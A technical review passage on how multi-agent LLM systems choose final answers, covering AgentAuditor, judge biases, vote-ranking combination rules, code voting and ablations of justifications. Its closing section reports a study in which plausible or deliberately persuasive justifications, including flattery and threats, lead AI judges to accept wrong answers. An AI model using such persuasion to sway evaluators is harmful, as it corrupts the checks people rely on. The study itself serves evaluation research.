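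AgentAuditor first splits each trace into steps, as in the table, each holding a single fact, inference or calculation. It then builds a tree from an empty root, adding one trace at a time. A separate program turns each step into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system compares this vector with those of the steps that already follow the current point in the tree. If the similarity to the closest one reaches a threshold τ, the system merges the two steps. Otherwise, the new step starts a branch.

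Suppose τ is 0.85. The three opening steps are paraphrases and score above 0.85, so they merge into one. B's second step scores 0.70 against A's, so it starts a new branch. C's second step scores 0.92 against B's, so it joins that branch. The tree now has one trunk step and two branches, and it records which agents took each.

Next the system looks for every point with two or more continuations. Here there is one, just after the printing rate. It gives the auditor the shared steps up to that point, the next few steps of each branch, and the number of agents on each. The auditor applies a rubric with five headings:

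- the facts and the arithmetic are correct;
- each step follows from the ones before;
- the argument respects the conditions of the problem;
- any assumptions are explicit and reasonable;
- the reasoning is concise.

The arithmetic is right on both branches. But the 10-minute branch violates the problem's conditions by counting the pause as printing time, so the auditor should choose A's branch. There is no further split, and the system returns 96 after a single call.

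In a larger tree, the auditor repeats this at each split along the branch it has chosen. Because one mistake near the root would permanently discard the correct line of reasoning, the system can keep several branches. If these end in different answers, the auditor compares them again, or solves the problem itself and looks for the matching answer. If that doesn't settle the choice, the system takes the most common answer among the agents. The final choice can therefore depend on the auditor's own solution or a vote count, although the method is mainly about comparing arguments.

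Merging can also hide a disagreement between agents. "5 + 3 = 8 minutes" and "5 + 2 + 3 = 10 minutes" are almost the same sentence. If the similarity measure treats them as equivalent, they are merged into one step, and the auditor never compares them, even though the answer depends on which is right. A higher similarity threshold prevents this but leaves paraphrases on separate branches.

#### Training against deference to the majority

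Even an auditor with the right evidence may choose the branch that more agents support. The auditor is instructed to judge by the quality of the process and disregard popularity, but its prompt also shows how many agents support each branch. Yang and colleagues therefore train the auditor on questions with known answers. They keep cases where one branch leads to the correct answer and another to a wrong one, and use the earliest relevant split as a training example.

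The examples include correct majorities as well as correct minorities. If the minority were right in every example, the auditor could learn to pick the smaller group without reading anything. Yang and colleagues also vary the order of the branches. The training then minimises

L = −E[log σ(β log(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − β log(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)))]

In this formula, x is the material about one split, y₊ is the choice of the correct branch, and y₋ is the choice of the wrong one. π is the probability that the auditor in training gives to a choice, and π₀ is the probability it gave before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, E is the average over the examples, and β sets how strongly training keeps the auditor close to its starting point. In the printer example, the loss falls when the auditor becomes more likely to choose the 8-minute branch and less likely to choose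 the 10-minute one than it was before training.

#### Results with small models

Yang and colleagues tested AgentAuditor on groups of three agents built from models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three mathematics test sets and one of general knowledge. When the agents first debated for three rounds, a vote over their final answers averaged 56.31 per cent accuracy, a plain judge that read the full traces averaged 55.87, and AgentAuditor averaged 59.92. With three other ways of organising the agents, AgentAuditor beat the vote by 2.7 to 3.4 points, while the plain judge again did about as well as the vote or slightly worse.

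When the majority was wrong and a minority was right, AgentAuditor chose the correct answer 65.35 per cent of the time on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and 81.82 per cent on AMC (competition maths problems). The plain judge did so 6.70 and 72.73 per cent of the time. A majority vote scores zero on these questions by definition. But AgentAuditor also overturned 2.72 per cent of correct majorities on GSM8K and 8.33 per cent on AMC. The AMC figures may rest on very few questions, since 9 right out of 11 would give 81.82 per cent.

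These comparisons are between a trained auditor and an untrained judge, so they do not separate the effect of the tree from the effect of training. Yang and colleagues separate the two effects on two sets of factual questions, where every method chose from the same stored candidate answers.

| Method | MuSiQue | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 29.79% | 59.87% |
| Plain judge reading full traces | 30.45% | 58.53% |
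| AgentAuditor, prompt only | 32.31% | 60.93% |
| AgentAuditor, trained | 34.17% | 63.37% |

The untrained auditor beat the vote by 2.5 points on MuSiQue and 1.1 on TriviaQA. Training added another 1.9 and 2.4 points, respectively. So the tree helps somewhat without training, but most of the gain on TriviaQA comes from training. The comparison lacks a plain judge trained on the same examples.

A selector can recover many correct minority answers and still be less accurate than a majority vote. On TriviaQA, the plain judge recovered 53.0 per cent of the correct answers that the vote had missed, while the trained auditor recovered only 47.7 per cent. But the plain judge scored below the vote overall, because it rejected too many correct majority answers.

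AgentAuditor also used fewer tokens than the plain judge, 973 per question against 1,762, because it reads excerpts. Its accuracy advantage shrank as the agents improved. On GSM8K after debate, the advantage was 3.7 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.4 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the vote already scored 93.63 per cent. These experiments don't show how much the tree would add for much larger models on problems hard enough to make them disagree.

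### Position, length and the selector's own family

A selector can prefer a candidate for reasons unrelated to the candidate's argument. Land warns that a judge may favour candidates near the start or end of the prompt, longer traces, and text in the judge's own style. Land's system does not correct for any of these biases.

A designer can check for position bias by running the selector again with the candidates in a different order. If the selector decides some pairs by position alone and the rest by content, swapping the two candidates reverses its choice on exactly the pairs decided by position. The designer can then treat those pairs as ties. For lists, the designer can give each of several judges a different order as a precaution. Land's three judges all read the candidates in the same order, and shuffling would have added no calls.

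Yang and colleagues tested the trained auditor by reordering the branches, which changed 11.9 per cent of its decisions on MuSiQue and 6.1 per cent on TriviaQA. Accuracy changed little, rising by 0.3 points on MuSiQue and falling by about 1 point on TriviaQA, and they conclude that the auditor judges by content.

That conclusion is too generous, because accuracy stays level whenever changes for the better and for the worse cancel out, and the decisions did change. The agents disagreed on only about 60 per cent of the MuSiQue questions. If the 11.9 per cent rate of changed decisions covers all questions, roughly one in five disputed decisions changed when the order did. Some of those reversals could be due to randomness in the auditor's output, which a second run in the original order would measure. An auditor not trained on shuffled branches may well be more sensitive to order.

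Length bias needs a different test, because a longer justification may also be better. The designer can have a model rewrite every justification to the same length, keeping each premise and step, and see whether the selector's choices shift away from the candidates whose justifications were longest. Someone has to check the rewrites, since a dropped premise would change the argument. AgentAuditor reduces the problem by showing only the next few steps of each branch, however long the full traces are.

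Telling the selector to prefer brevity is a cruder remedy. AgentAuditor's rubric rewards concise reasoning. *Reasoning Court* instructs its judge to choose the shorter of two equivalent answers on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, because the scoring counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches a short reference answer. Neither approach is evidence that length has stopped influencing the choice, and a preference for short justifications can penalise a careful argument.

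Researchers can test whether a selector prefers answers from its own model family by changing the selector and keeping the candidates fixed. In Rakshit and Flanigan's experiment, changing the verifier moved accuracy from 56.09 to 59.29 per cent on the same three explained answers, a difference of about 26 questions. They do not report which model's answers each verifier chose, so the difference could reflect skill, self-preference or both. When DeepSeek-R1 chose among three of its own answers, accuracy rose only from 56.33 to 56.46 per cent. This result does not measure self-preference either, because DeepSeek-R1 had no other model's answers to choose from.

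Avoiding judges from the candidates' model family altogether can lower accuracy. In Land's system, GPT-5.2 produced 21 of the 29 candidates and served as all three judges. Land saw the risk in this overlap, but in informal tests a panel of judges from three companies did worse than three copies of GPT-5.2.

A sharper test uses only questions where the candidate from the selector's own family is wrong and another candidate is right. The designer compares how often the selector picks that wrong candidate with how often an equally accurate selector from another family does. A gap may still reflect a mistake the selector shares with its family rather than a preference for familiar style. Having a third model reword all the candidates before selection helps to distinguish the two, since rewording removes the style but leaves the mistake.

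## Deciding how far the selector may overrule the vote

After a selector ranks the candidates, the system needs a rule for choosing the final answer. It can take a majority vote and ignore the ranking, report the selector's first choice, or combine the vote with the ranking.

### Three rules for one set of candidates

Ji and colleagues put all three rules on one scale. A judge ranks k candidates from best to worst, and each candidate receives the weight

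w = (k − i)^t

Here i is the candidate's rank, from 0 for the best of eight candidates to 7 for the worst. The exponent t sets how much influence the judge has. The system adds the weights of all candidates that give the same answer and reports the answer with the largest total.

Suppose the judge ranks eight candidates, with the correct answer in first, second and fifth place and the same wrong answer in the other five. With t = 0, every candidate has a weight of 1, which makes this a majority vote, and the wrong answer wins 5 to 3. With t = 1, the weights run from 8 for first place down to 1 for last, and the correct answer wins with 8 + 7 + 4 = 19 against 6 + 5 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 17.

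A combination can also keep the judge's mistake from overruling a correct majority. Suppose the judge ranks eight responses, and the same wrong answer comes first, seventh and eighth, while the correct answer comes second through sixth. Reporting the judge's first choice gives the wrong answer, but with t = 1 the correct answer wins by 25 to 11.

The table shows the smallest number of agreeing candidates, out of eight, that can win when the judge ranks them at the top and all the others agree on a different answer.

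| t | Rule | Smallest group that can win |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Majority vote | 5 |
| 1 | Combination | 3 |
| 2, 3 or 4 | Combination | 2 |
| 5 | First choice | 1 |

At t = 5 the top candidate has a weight of 8⁵ = 32,768, which exceeds the other seven combined (29,008), so the judge's first choice always wins. From t = 2 to t = 4 the judge can overturn a majority of six out of eight, but a single candidate cannot beat seven that agree. These limits depend on the number of candidates; with sixteen, t = 5 would no longer guarantee that the first choice wins.

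### How well a judge ranks

Giving the judge influence makes sense only if its ranking carries information. Rank AUC measures this as the probability that the judge ranks a randomly chosen correct candidate above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A random order gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. The 19-to-17 example has 3 × 5 = 15 pairs of a correct and an incorrect candidate. The judge ranks the correct one higher in 13 of them, so the rank AUC is 0.87.

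A selector can have a high rank AUC and still put a wrong answer first. If it ranks the only correct candidate of eight second, that candidate is above six of the seven wrong ones, so the rank AUC is 0.86.

Ji and colleagues measured rank AUC on 15,336 difficult reasoning questions from four datasets. The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the candidates and ranked them in pools of eight. When ranking, it saw the justifications in shuffled order without the chosen answers, though a justification can reveal its conclusion.

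The rank AUC rose steeply with availability. On the questions that the model most rarely answered correctly, it fell below 0.5, which means that the judge tended to rank wrong candidates above right ones. Ji and colleagues fitted the curve

AUC(p) = 0.5 + A · σ(β(logit p − logit m))

where p is availability, logit p is log(p / (1 − p)), and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A is the total rise above chance, β the steepness of the curve and m the availability at which half of the rise has occurred. For these questions m was 14.7 per cent. The curve cannot go below 0.5, so it does not capture the judge's worse-than-chance results at the bottom.

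A judge's better performance at high availability is more likely due to easier questions than to the larger share of correct candidates. When a model rarely finds the right answer, its justifications for right and wrong answers are also harder to tell apart. To test whether the share of correct candidates explained the improvement, Ji and colleagues built pools that always held two correct and six incorrect candidates. The rank AUC still rose with availability, and the halfway point was 12.2 per cent.

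The judge's reliability also depends on the questions and on the model that writes the candidates. In pools of two correct and six incorrect candidates, the rank AUC was 0.858 on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of academic questions, and 0.557 on MuSR, which includes murder mysteries. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the halfway point was 28.6 per cent for multiple-choice questions and 36.9 per cent for open ones. With the same DeepSeek judge, the average rank AUC for candidates from another model, Mimo v2.5, was 0.849 whether or not Mimo reasoned before answering, but the rank AUC depended strongly on availability only when Mimo had reasoned. A designer therefore can't assume that a judge will be as reliable on one set of candidates as it was on another.

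### What the rules do with the same candidates

Adding a judge may do little to protect correct minority answers. In the medical experiment by Ji and colleagues described earlier, a vote over five responses was right 41.06 per cent of the time. An open committee, whose agents read one another's responses and revised their own before a final judge decided, was right 42.20 per cent of the time, a gain of 1.14 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.42 to 1.90). The committee used more than twice as many tokens as the vote.

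Another method, an anonymous evidence board, pooled the evidence from five responses without showing the judge which answer each item supported or how many agents had given each answer. It scored 41.89 per cent, and the confidence interval for its lead over the vote included zero.

The ceiling for these systems was 13 to 14 percentage points above their final accuracy. When the most common initial answer was wrong and a minority of agents had the right one, the committee still reported the common wrong answer 73.25 per cent of the time, and the evidence board 59.61 per cent. In a separate test, forcing five agents through six rounds of discussion used 33 to 49 times as many tokens as a single agent, with no consistent gain in accuracy.

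To isolate the effect of the final rule, Ji and colleagues then stored five pools of eight candidates for each of 16,278 multiple-choice questions (81,390 pools in total), together with one judge's ranking of each pool. They applied every rule to these same pools and rankings, so only the rule changed.

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One candidate at random | 42.53% |
| The judge's ranking, shuffled | 42.47% |
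| Majority vote | 63.82% |
| The judge's first choice | 69.04% |
| Combination, t = 2 to 4 | 70.82–70.95% |

The judge's first choice beat the vote by 5.22 points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.85 to 5.59), and the combination beat it by about 7. A shuffled ranking did no better than a random pick, so the gain came from the judge's ordering. The three combinations scored almost the same, possibly because they share the limit in the earlier table that two candidates can beat the rest but one can't beat seven that agree.

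The first choice was ahead on all five question sets, by 4.3 points on MMLU-Pro, 4.7 on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, 5.9 on GPQA (graduate-level science), 7.9 on the medical set and 10.6 on MuSR. The medical gain stands out because the open committee had gained only about 1 point on the same questions, but the candidates were different, and there were eight instead of five.

The way Ji and colleagues generated candidates probably made the vote look weaker than it would be in ordinary use. To vary the justifications, they prompted the model to consider one particular option at a time, cycling through the options. The model could reject the suggested option, but some samples may have followed the suggestion to a wrong answer. The researchers also kept sampling, within limits, until a question had at least two correct and six incorrect candidates. As a result, only 363 of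 the 16,278 questions had candidates that were all right or all wrong. Without these steps, a strong model would repeat the same answer far more often, leaving a selector less to correct.

### Where overruling the vote costs accuracy

Despite the average gain, there are losses on questions the agents usually get right. Ji and colleagues compared the first choice with the vote at different levels of availability.

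| Share of sampled answers that are correct | First choice compared with the vote |
|---|---|
| Above 0 and below 12.5% | +6.02 points |
| 12.5% to 62.5% | +7.87 points |
| Above 62.5% and below 100% | −3.22 points |

The judge's rank AUC is lowest when correct answers are rarest, so the gain in the top row of the table does not show that it ranks well there. Even a poor judge can beat the vote on such questions. If one candidate of eight is correct and the other seven agree, a random pick is right 12.5 per cent of the time and a vote never is.

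When most of the candidates are correct, the vote is reliable, and the judge has more chances to overturn a right answer than to fix a wrong one. On questions where at least half, but not all, of the sampled answers were correct, the vote did better than the first choice on 17.6 per cent and worse on 8.7 per cent.

Whether the first choice beats the vote overall depends on the mix of questions. If every question fell into one of the two higher bands, the first choice would lose once more than about 71 per cent were in the highest band, because 0.71 × 3.22 roughly equals 0.29 × 7.87. A system that receives mostly easy questions could easily exceed that share.

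The first choice's advantage over the vote also shrinks as candidates are added. It led by 13.52 points with two candidates, where a vote can only break a disagreement at random. With 14 candidates it led by 0.75 points, and with 16 it trailed by 0.34 points; both confidence intervals included zero. In larger pools, a correct answer that the model finds fairly often can collect enough votes to win. This comparison covers only the first choice, so a combination could still beat the vote at 16 candidates.

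Ji and colleagues estimated from token prices that judging cost between $0.10 and $0.39 per 1,000 additional correct answers with up to six candidates, and $6.28 with 14. With 16 candidates, judging produced no additional correct answers.

The judge's gain over the vote depended on more than the size of the pool. With 16 candidates from Mimo v2.5 and its reasoning switched off, the vote was right on 20.28 per cent of questions and the DeepSeek judge's first choice on 57.73 per cent. With reasoning switched on, the figures were 61.83 and 64.79 per cent. Part of the larger gain may come from the prompts. A model that answers without reasoning may tend to adopt whichever option the prompt suggests, which would spread its votes across the options.

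He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, studied the decision to overrule directly. Three agents, built on models from different companies, debated 1,754 questions from six benchmarks. They ended in a two-to-one split on 686 questions, and on 175 of these, or 25.5 per cent, the lone agent was right. The vote scored 74.3 per cent, and a perfect selector would have scored 84.3 per cent. To measure whether a set of overrides is worthwhile, He and colleagues define the net gain:

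NG = (CF − WF) / N

CF (correct flips) is the number of questions on which the system replaces a wrong majority answer with the right one. WF (wrong flips) is the number on which it replaces a right majority answer with a wrong one, and N is the total number of questions. Flips between two wrong answers don't affect the net gain. A judge with 40 correct flips and 45 wrong ones has a negative net gain.

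So did the language-model judge in their experiment, even though it recovered more correct minority answers than their method did. Their method trains a small statistical classifier on 22 features of the debate, such as whether the lone agent kept its position and whether it introduced new arguments. The system overrules the majority only if the classifier's estimate that the minority is right exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold to give the highest net gain while preserving at least 95 per cent of correct majorities. Of the reversals that changed whether the answer was right, 81.2 per cent replaced a wrong answer with a right one.

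He and colleagues present the classifier as a way to avoid the errors that language models share. But eight of its 22 features come from GPT-4o, which reads the debate and scores both sides' reasoning, so a language model still contributes to the decision. They also chose each benchmark's threshold using predictions for that benchmark's own questions. If they measured the gain on the same predictions, the result would be biased towards a gain, because the search could always pick a threshold high enough to prevent most flips. The limit on lost majorities is useful for any selector.

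### Overruling only with checkable evidence

Zhang and colleagues argue that designers should restrict what a judge may overrule before trying to improve its scores. They tested four rules on the same stored candidates, which came from four versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, each trained with a different reward. The judge was a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

Their rule for questions with supporting documents uses three answers: the majority's answer m, the judge's preferred answer s, and a new answer r that a model derives independently from the documents. An answer counts as certified if its exact words appear in the documents. The system then goes through these steps:

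1. If m is certified, report m.
2. If m is not certified but s is, report s.
3. If neither is certified but r is, report r.
4. If none of them is certified, report m.

In the World Cup example, suppose two agents answer Dubai, one answers Doha, and the judge prefers Doha. If the documents mention Doha but not Dubai, the rule lets the judge overrule the majority. But if one document says some visitors stayed in Dubai, both answers count as certified and the wrong majority stands. The check only tests whether an answer's words appear in the documents, not whether they answer the question. It also rejects correct paraphrases, and it can reject a correct "yes" because that word may not appear in the documents.

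The table gives the share of correct answers on GSM8K's arithmetic problems and on HotpotQA's questions, which require information from several pages and are scored by exact match. Each p-value in brackets compares that row with the evidence-locked rule. It is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two rules were equally good.

| Rule | GSM8K, 500 questions | HotpotQA, 300 questions | HotpotQA check, 30 questions |
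|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 55.4% (p = 0.003) | 15.3% (p = 0.070) | 13.3% (p = 0.125) |
| Majority vote | 55.8% (p = 0.036) | 15.3% (p = 0.031) | 20.0% (p = 0.50) |
| Judge's first choice | 56.8% (p = 0.14) | 15.7% (p = 0.063) | 10.0% (p = 0.063) |
| Evidence-locked rule | 58.2% | 17.3% | 26.7% |

With full authority to overrule the vote, the judge beat it by 1.0 point, or five questions, on GSM8K and by one question out of 300 on HotpotQA. On the 30-question check, which Zhang and colleagues ran after fixing every detail of the rule, the judge got three answers right and the vote got six, a gap of 10 points. A three-question gap cannot give a p-value below 0.25 in the test they used, regardless of which questions each method got right, so their claim that the judge destroys accuracy needs a much larger sample.

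The evidence-locked rule scored highest in all three columns, and it beat the vote at the 0.05 level on both larger sets. Its lead over the judge's first choice was not significant at that level in any column. In the 30-question check, it departed from the majority eight times, four times for the judge's choice and four times for a newly derived answer, and it never replaced a correct majority answer with a wrong one. But the majority was correct on only six of the 30 questions, so this is weak evidence of how often the rule would make that mistake in general.

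Zhang and colleagues attribute the whole improvement over the vote to limits on what the judge may overrule, but their own rule for arithmetic doesn't fit that explanation on GSM8K. Under that rule, a model solves the problem again and checks its result, and the system reports the result if it can extract a number from it. Otherwise the system falls back on the majority answer. The judge's preference plays no part. The gain on GSM8K is therefore evidence for solving and checking the problem again, which can produce an answer that none of the agents gave. The HotpotQA results come closer to testing limits on the judge's authority, although newly derived answers contributed there too.

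The models were also weak by the standards of 2026, and all the candidates came from one training run of each version. A prompt-formatting error lowered the scores further. Stronger agents would leave fewer errors to correct, and a stronger judge might work well with looser limits on overruling the vote. Requiring evidence before an override is sensible, but these experiments are too small to show how much it helps.

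### A task where voting did better

In screening abstracts for systematic reviews, combining opinions worked better than letting a judge decide. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a medical question, and reviewers may have to read thousands of abstracts to find them. *LLM-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Abstract Screening towards Automated Systematic Reviews* (Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade, 2026) tested several methods on 28 reviews with 66,622 documents.

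Three inexpensive 2024 models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) answered a question about each inclusion criterion and gave reasons. Another program scored how positive each reply was. The voting method averaged the three models' scores and added them up over the criteria, so it kept degrees of support instead of counting yes and no answers. For comparison, a stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, read all the answers and reasons. In one version it gave its own verdict, and in another it graded the three models and used the grades as weights in the average.

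| Measure | Averaged vote | Judge's verdict | Judge's grades as weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading saved, 8 reviews of diagnostic tests | 68.0% | 55.0% | 59.3% |
| Reading saved, 20 reviews of treatments | 60.6% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Ranking quality, diagnostic tests | 0.341 | 0.284 | 0.345 |
| Ranking quality, treatments | 0.462 | 0.427 | 0.452 |

"Reading saved" is how much less a reviewer has to read, compared with reading in random order, to find 95 per cent of the relevant studies. Ranking quality is mean average precision, which is higher when relevant studies come near the top of the list. The averaged vote was clearly ahead on reading saved and roughly level with the weighted version on ranking quality. A blend of the two judge methods ranked studies slightly better than the vote, at 0.352 and 0.463. The judge cost more than 14 times as much as the vote.

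Akinseloyin and colleagues credit the vote's success to the variety of the models, whose rankings correlated only moderately (0.48 to 0.56). The task probably matters too, because screening requires ordering thousands of documents, and averaging three graded scores gives a finer ordering than a single verdict. The judge also did better when it kept all three scores than when it replaced them.

The judge may also have favoured models from its own family. On the reviews of treatments, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash performed about equally well on their own, but the judge named Gemini's answer best 45 per cent of the time and GPT-4o mini's 14 per cent. Newer judges might do better, but many tasks like this one need a cheap, graded decision on every item, and paying a judge to read each justification is hard to defend when an average does as well.

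### When no two answers match

Voting works only if equivalent answers can be counted together. This is easy with multiple-choice questions and numbers, but two correct computer programs almost never match word for word, so each one gets a single vote and the count is useless.

Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, have programs vote by what they do. They run each program on a set of test inputs and compare the outputs. A program cᵢ scores one point for every other program and every input on which the outputs agree:

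S(cᵢ) = Σⱼ≠ᵢ Σₖ 1(oᵢₖ = oⱼₖ)

Here oᵢₖ is the output of program i on input k, and the final term is 1 if the outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. The system reports the program with the highest score. Suppose three agents each write a program to find the largest number in a list.

| Program | Method | Output for 3, 7, 2 | Output for −5, −1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sorts the list and takes the last number | 7 | −1 | 3 |
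| B | Remembers the largest number so far, starting from the first in the list | 7 | −1 | 3 |
| C | Remembers the largest number so far, starting from 0 | 7 | 0 | 2 |

The three programs differ as text, but A and B give the same outputs on both lists. C loses because it fails when every number is negative. Nobody has to know the correct outputs, but the test inputs must include a case that exposes the error. The programs would tie if the only test were the list 3, 7, 2.

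On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, one 4-billion-parameter model solved 30.8 per cent of problems with a single attempt and 41.2 per cent when it voted in this way over 64 attempts. At least one attempt was right on 48.9 per cent of problems. The method roughly matched or beat one that groups the programs by their behaviour and then has a language model compare the groups. Launer and colleagues used the benchmark's own test inputs, so a system that has to invent its inputs may do worse.

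Other methods differ in how they treat partial agreement. *Semantic Voting* (2026) groups programs only if they behave identically on every input, including the type of any error, and returns the shortest program from the largest group. Launer and colleagues give credit for partial agreement because a strict rule could split the votes of two valid programs that differ on one unusual input.

All these methods rely on correct programs agreeing more than wrong ones do. *CoSPlay* (2026) argues that correct programs share one set of outputs while wrong programs usually scatter, so adding random inputs makes it harder for programs to match any particular wrong set. But Launer and colleagues found that their models often agreed on incorrect solutions. More inputs will separate programs that are wrong in different ways, but not those written by agents that misread the problem in the same way.

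Written answers such as explanations, diagnoses or plans are harder to count because they can't be run to see whether they match. A model has to decide which ones mean the same thing. Ji and colleagues used a model for a similar task, comparing open answers with a reference, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 120 of 124 answers. That works for short answers, but two long plans may agree on most points and differ on the one that matters, so grouping them requires judging their content. If the answers can't be grouped sensibly, the only one of the three rules that still applies is to take the selector's first choice.

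### Choosing the rule on held-out questions

A designer can't see, for a new question, whether the majority is right. Questions with known answers show how often it is and whether the judge can recognise the exceptions. Ji and colleagues recommend checking whether the agents produce correct answers at all, then testing the judge on those agents' candidates, and then comparing a few rules on held-out data. In practice this could take the following steps:

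1. **Store the candidates.** Collect several hundred questions that resemble the ones the system will face. Run the actual agents on them, keep every answer and justification, and set half of the questions aside.

2. **Measure the room for improvement.** On the other half, compute the vote's accuracy and the ceiling. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DIANOIA*, a separate work from AgentAuditor, write a system's accuracy as the ceiling multiplied by the efficiency of the final choice. He and colleagues' vote, for example, had a ceiling of 84.3 per cent and an efficiency of 0.88, which gives 74.3 per cent. If the vote is already close to the ceiling, better or more varied agents will help more than any rule.

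3. **Test the judge.** Have it rank every pool once, with the candidates in random order. Compute the rank AUC separately for pools in which the correct answer is in the minority. If it is near 0.5 there, the judge has little ability to recognise the answers it is supposed to rescue.

4. **Compare the rules.** Apply the vote, the first choice and a few combinations to the stored rankings, which requires no further calls to a model. For each rule, count the wrong majorities it corrects and the correct majorities it loses. If losing a correct answer is especially costly, set a limit on such losses, as He and colleagues did.

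5. **Check that the gain is larger than chance.** Suppose a rule corrects the vote on 10 per cent of questions and spoils it on 5 per cent, a net gain of 5 points. The designer would need about 470 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gain at the 0.05 level. Thirty questions are nowhere near enough. If the result is unclear, the vote is the cheaper default.

6. **Test the chosen rule once on the questions set aside.** The best of several rules on one set of questions is partly the luckiest, so its score there is too optimistic.

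7. **Keep a record in use.** Zhang and colleagues suggest recording the default answer the judge must beat, the evidence it needs to do so, and how often it overrules the default with good and bad results. The last item requires someone to check a sample of the overrides. A new agent or judge calls for a new test, because the same judge can rank one model's candidates well and another's poorly.

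## Testing what the justifications add to the selector's accuracy

Since a selector can recognise a correct answer from its own knowledge, beating a vote does not show that the justifications helped it.

### Changing the justification and nothing else

A designer can measure what the justifications contribute by keeping the question and answer fixed and changing only the accompanying text. In the World Cup example, a judge could see the answer "Dubai" in four versions.

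| Version | Text that comes with "Dubai" | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | What the judge can do from its own knowledge |
| Original | Qatar hosted the tournament, and Dubai is its capital | The full effect of the justification |
| Empty | After weighing all the relevant facts, one conclusion stands out | The effect of having any text there at all |
| Borrowed | A justification that another agent wrote for a different answer | Whether it matters that the text supports this answer |

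The designer does the same with "Doha" and records the decisions on right and wrong answers separately. If the justifications help the judge tell right from wrong, it should reject wrong answers more often, right answers less often, or both. If the justifications only make answers sound right, the judge will reject right and wrong answers alike less often. Overall accuracy can hide the difference, because a judge that accepts everything scores well when most answers are right.

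For a selector that ranks candidates, the test compares the rank AUC in each version. Rakshit and Flanigan partly ran this test by comparing verifiers with and without explanations. They didn't include empty or borrowed texts, so their comparison couldn't show whether the verifiers used the explanations' content.

### Removing and swapping justifications

Ji and colleagues ran the test on 713 pools of eight candidates. Each pool had at least one correct candidate but more wrong ones, which is the situation where a selector can help most. The questions came from GPQA and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked the candidates in five versions of each pool.

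| What the judge read | Rank AUC |
|---|---|
| Answers and justifications | 0.684 |
| Justifications only | 0.655 |
| Answers only | 0.654 |
| Answers moved to other candidates | 0.568 |
| Justifications moved to other candidates | 0.482 |

Adding the justifications to the answers raised the rank AUC by only 0.030. Given a right and a wrong candidate, the judge ranked the right one higher about 68% of the time with the justifications and 65% without them. Ji and colleagues give no confidence interval for this gain, but their interval for a larger effect in the same experiment extends about 0.035 to either side, so the gain could be due to chance.

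The judge was as accurate with only the justifications as with only the answers, but this doesn't show that the justifications are a separate source of information. A judge can usually tell which option a justification supports, so if it can already answer the question, it can pick the right option in either version.

Swapping the justifications hurt the judge's ranking far more than leaving them out. The rank AUC was 0.654 without justifications and 0.482 with swapped ones, which is no better than chance. The judge must have relied heavily on the justifications, because if it had ignored them, it could have ranked the swapped candidates by their answers, as it did when it saw only answers.

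Ji and colleagues report the effect of the swap as 0.173 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.139 to 0.208), measured against showing the justifications alone. They conclude that the judge relies on the match between a justification and its answer. The conclusion is fair, but 0.173 measures the harm from a mismatched justification, and the benefit of a matching one is much smaller, at 0.030.

A swap is also a harsh test because a candidate that states option C but argues for option B has no clear place in a ranking. A judge that relied on the argument would score badly on such candidates, even though relying on it might work well on ordinary ones. The judge does seem to have relied more on the argument than on the stated answer. Both kinds of swap produce mismatched pairs, but the judge did better when the justification stayed with its original candidate (0.568) than when the answer did (0.482).

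These results come from one judge model and from pools that Ji and colleagues picked for diagnosis, many of which cover questions where the judge ranks poorly. On the questions with the fewest correct answers, the intervals for both swap effects included zero, presumably because the judge's ranking was of little use even before the swaps. Justifications might add more on questions where the judge can follow the argument but couldn't answer correctly without it.

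### Right and wrong answers both become easier to accept

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the fixed-answer test to questions about images. Their benchmark, JUPE, uses medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions, 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly, and wrote the justifications. The judges were 14 models that can read images and text.

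Each judge saw the image, the question, one answer and at most one justification, but no reference answer. It then chose one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". Cai and colleagues counted the two "incorrect" verdicts as rejections.

| Text that came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification, written after the answer | 29.7% | 12.6% |
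| Reasoning trace, written with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Empty text | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Trace from another question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

The plain justifications lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, the reasoning traces by 13.8 and the persuasive arguments by 12.5. The rejection rate for right answers fell by 11 to 12 points. A judge accepted 36 to 39 per cent of the wrong answers it had called "definitely incorrect" once they came with a plausible justification. With the empty text it accepted 10 per cent of them, which roughly indicates how many verdicts change for no good reason.

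The last two rows of the table show that not all text makes a judge lenient. Empty text made the judges slightly stricter, and a trace from another question made them reject more than half of the right answers. They detected whether the text supported the answer, as the judge in the swap experiment did, but largely failed to detect whether it was true of the image.

Deliberate persuasion added nothing on average. Cai and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini rewrite the reasoning traces with 41 techniques, including compliments, expert endorsement and threats, and had three models rate how much rhetoric each technique produced. The ratings did not correlate with the drop in the rate at which wrong answers were rejected. Threats, the most rhetorical technique, lowered that rate by 15.2 points, and packing in as much information as possible, the least rhetorical, lowered it by 14.4.

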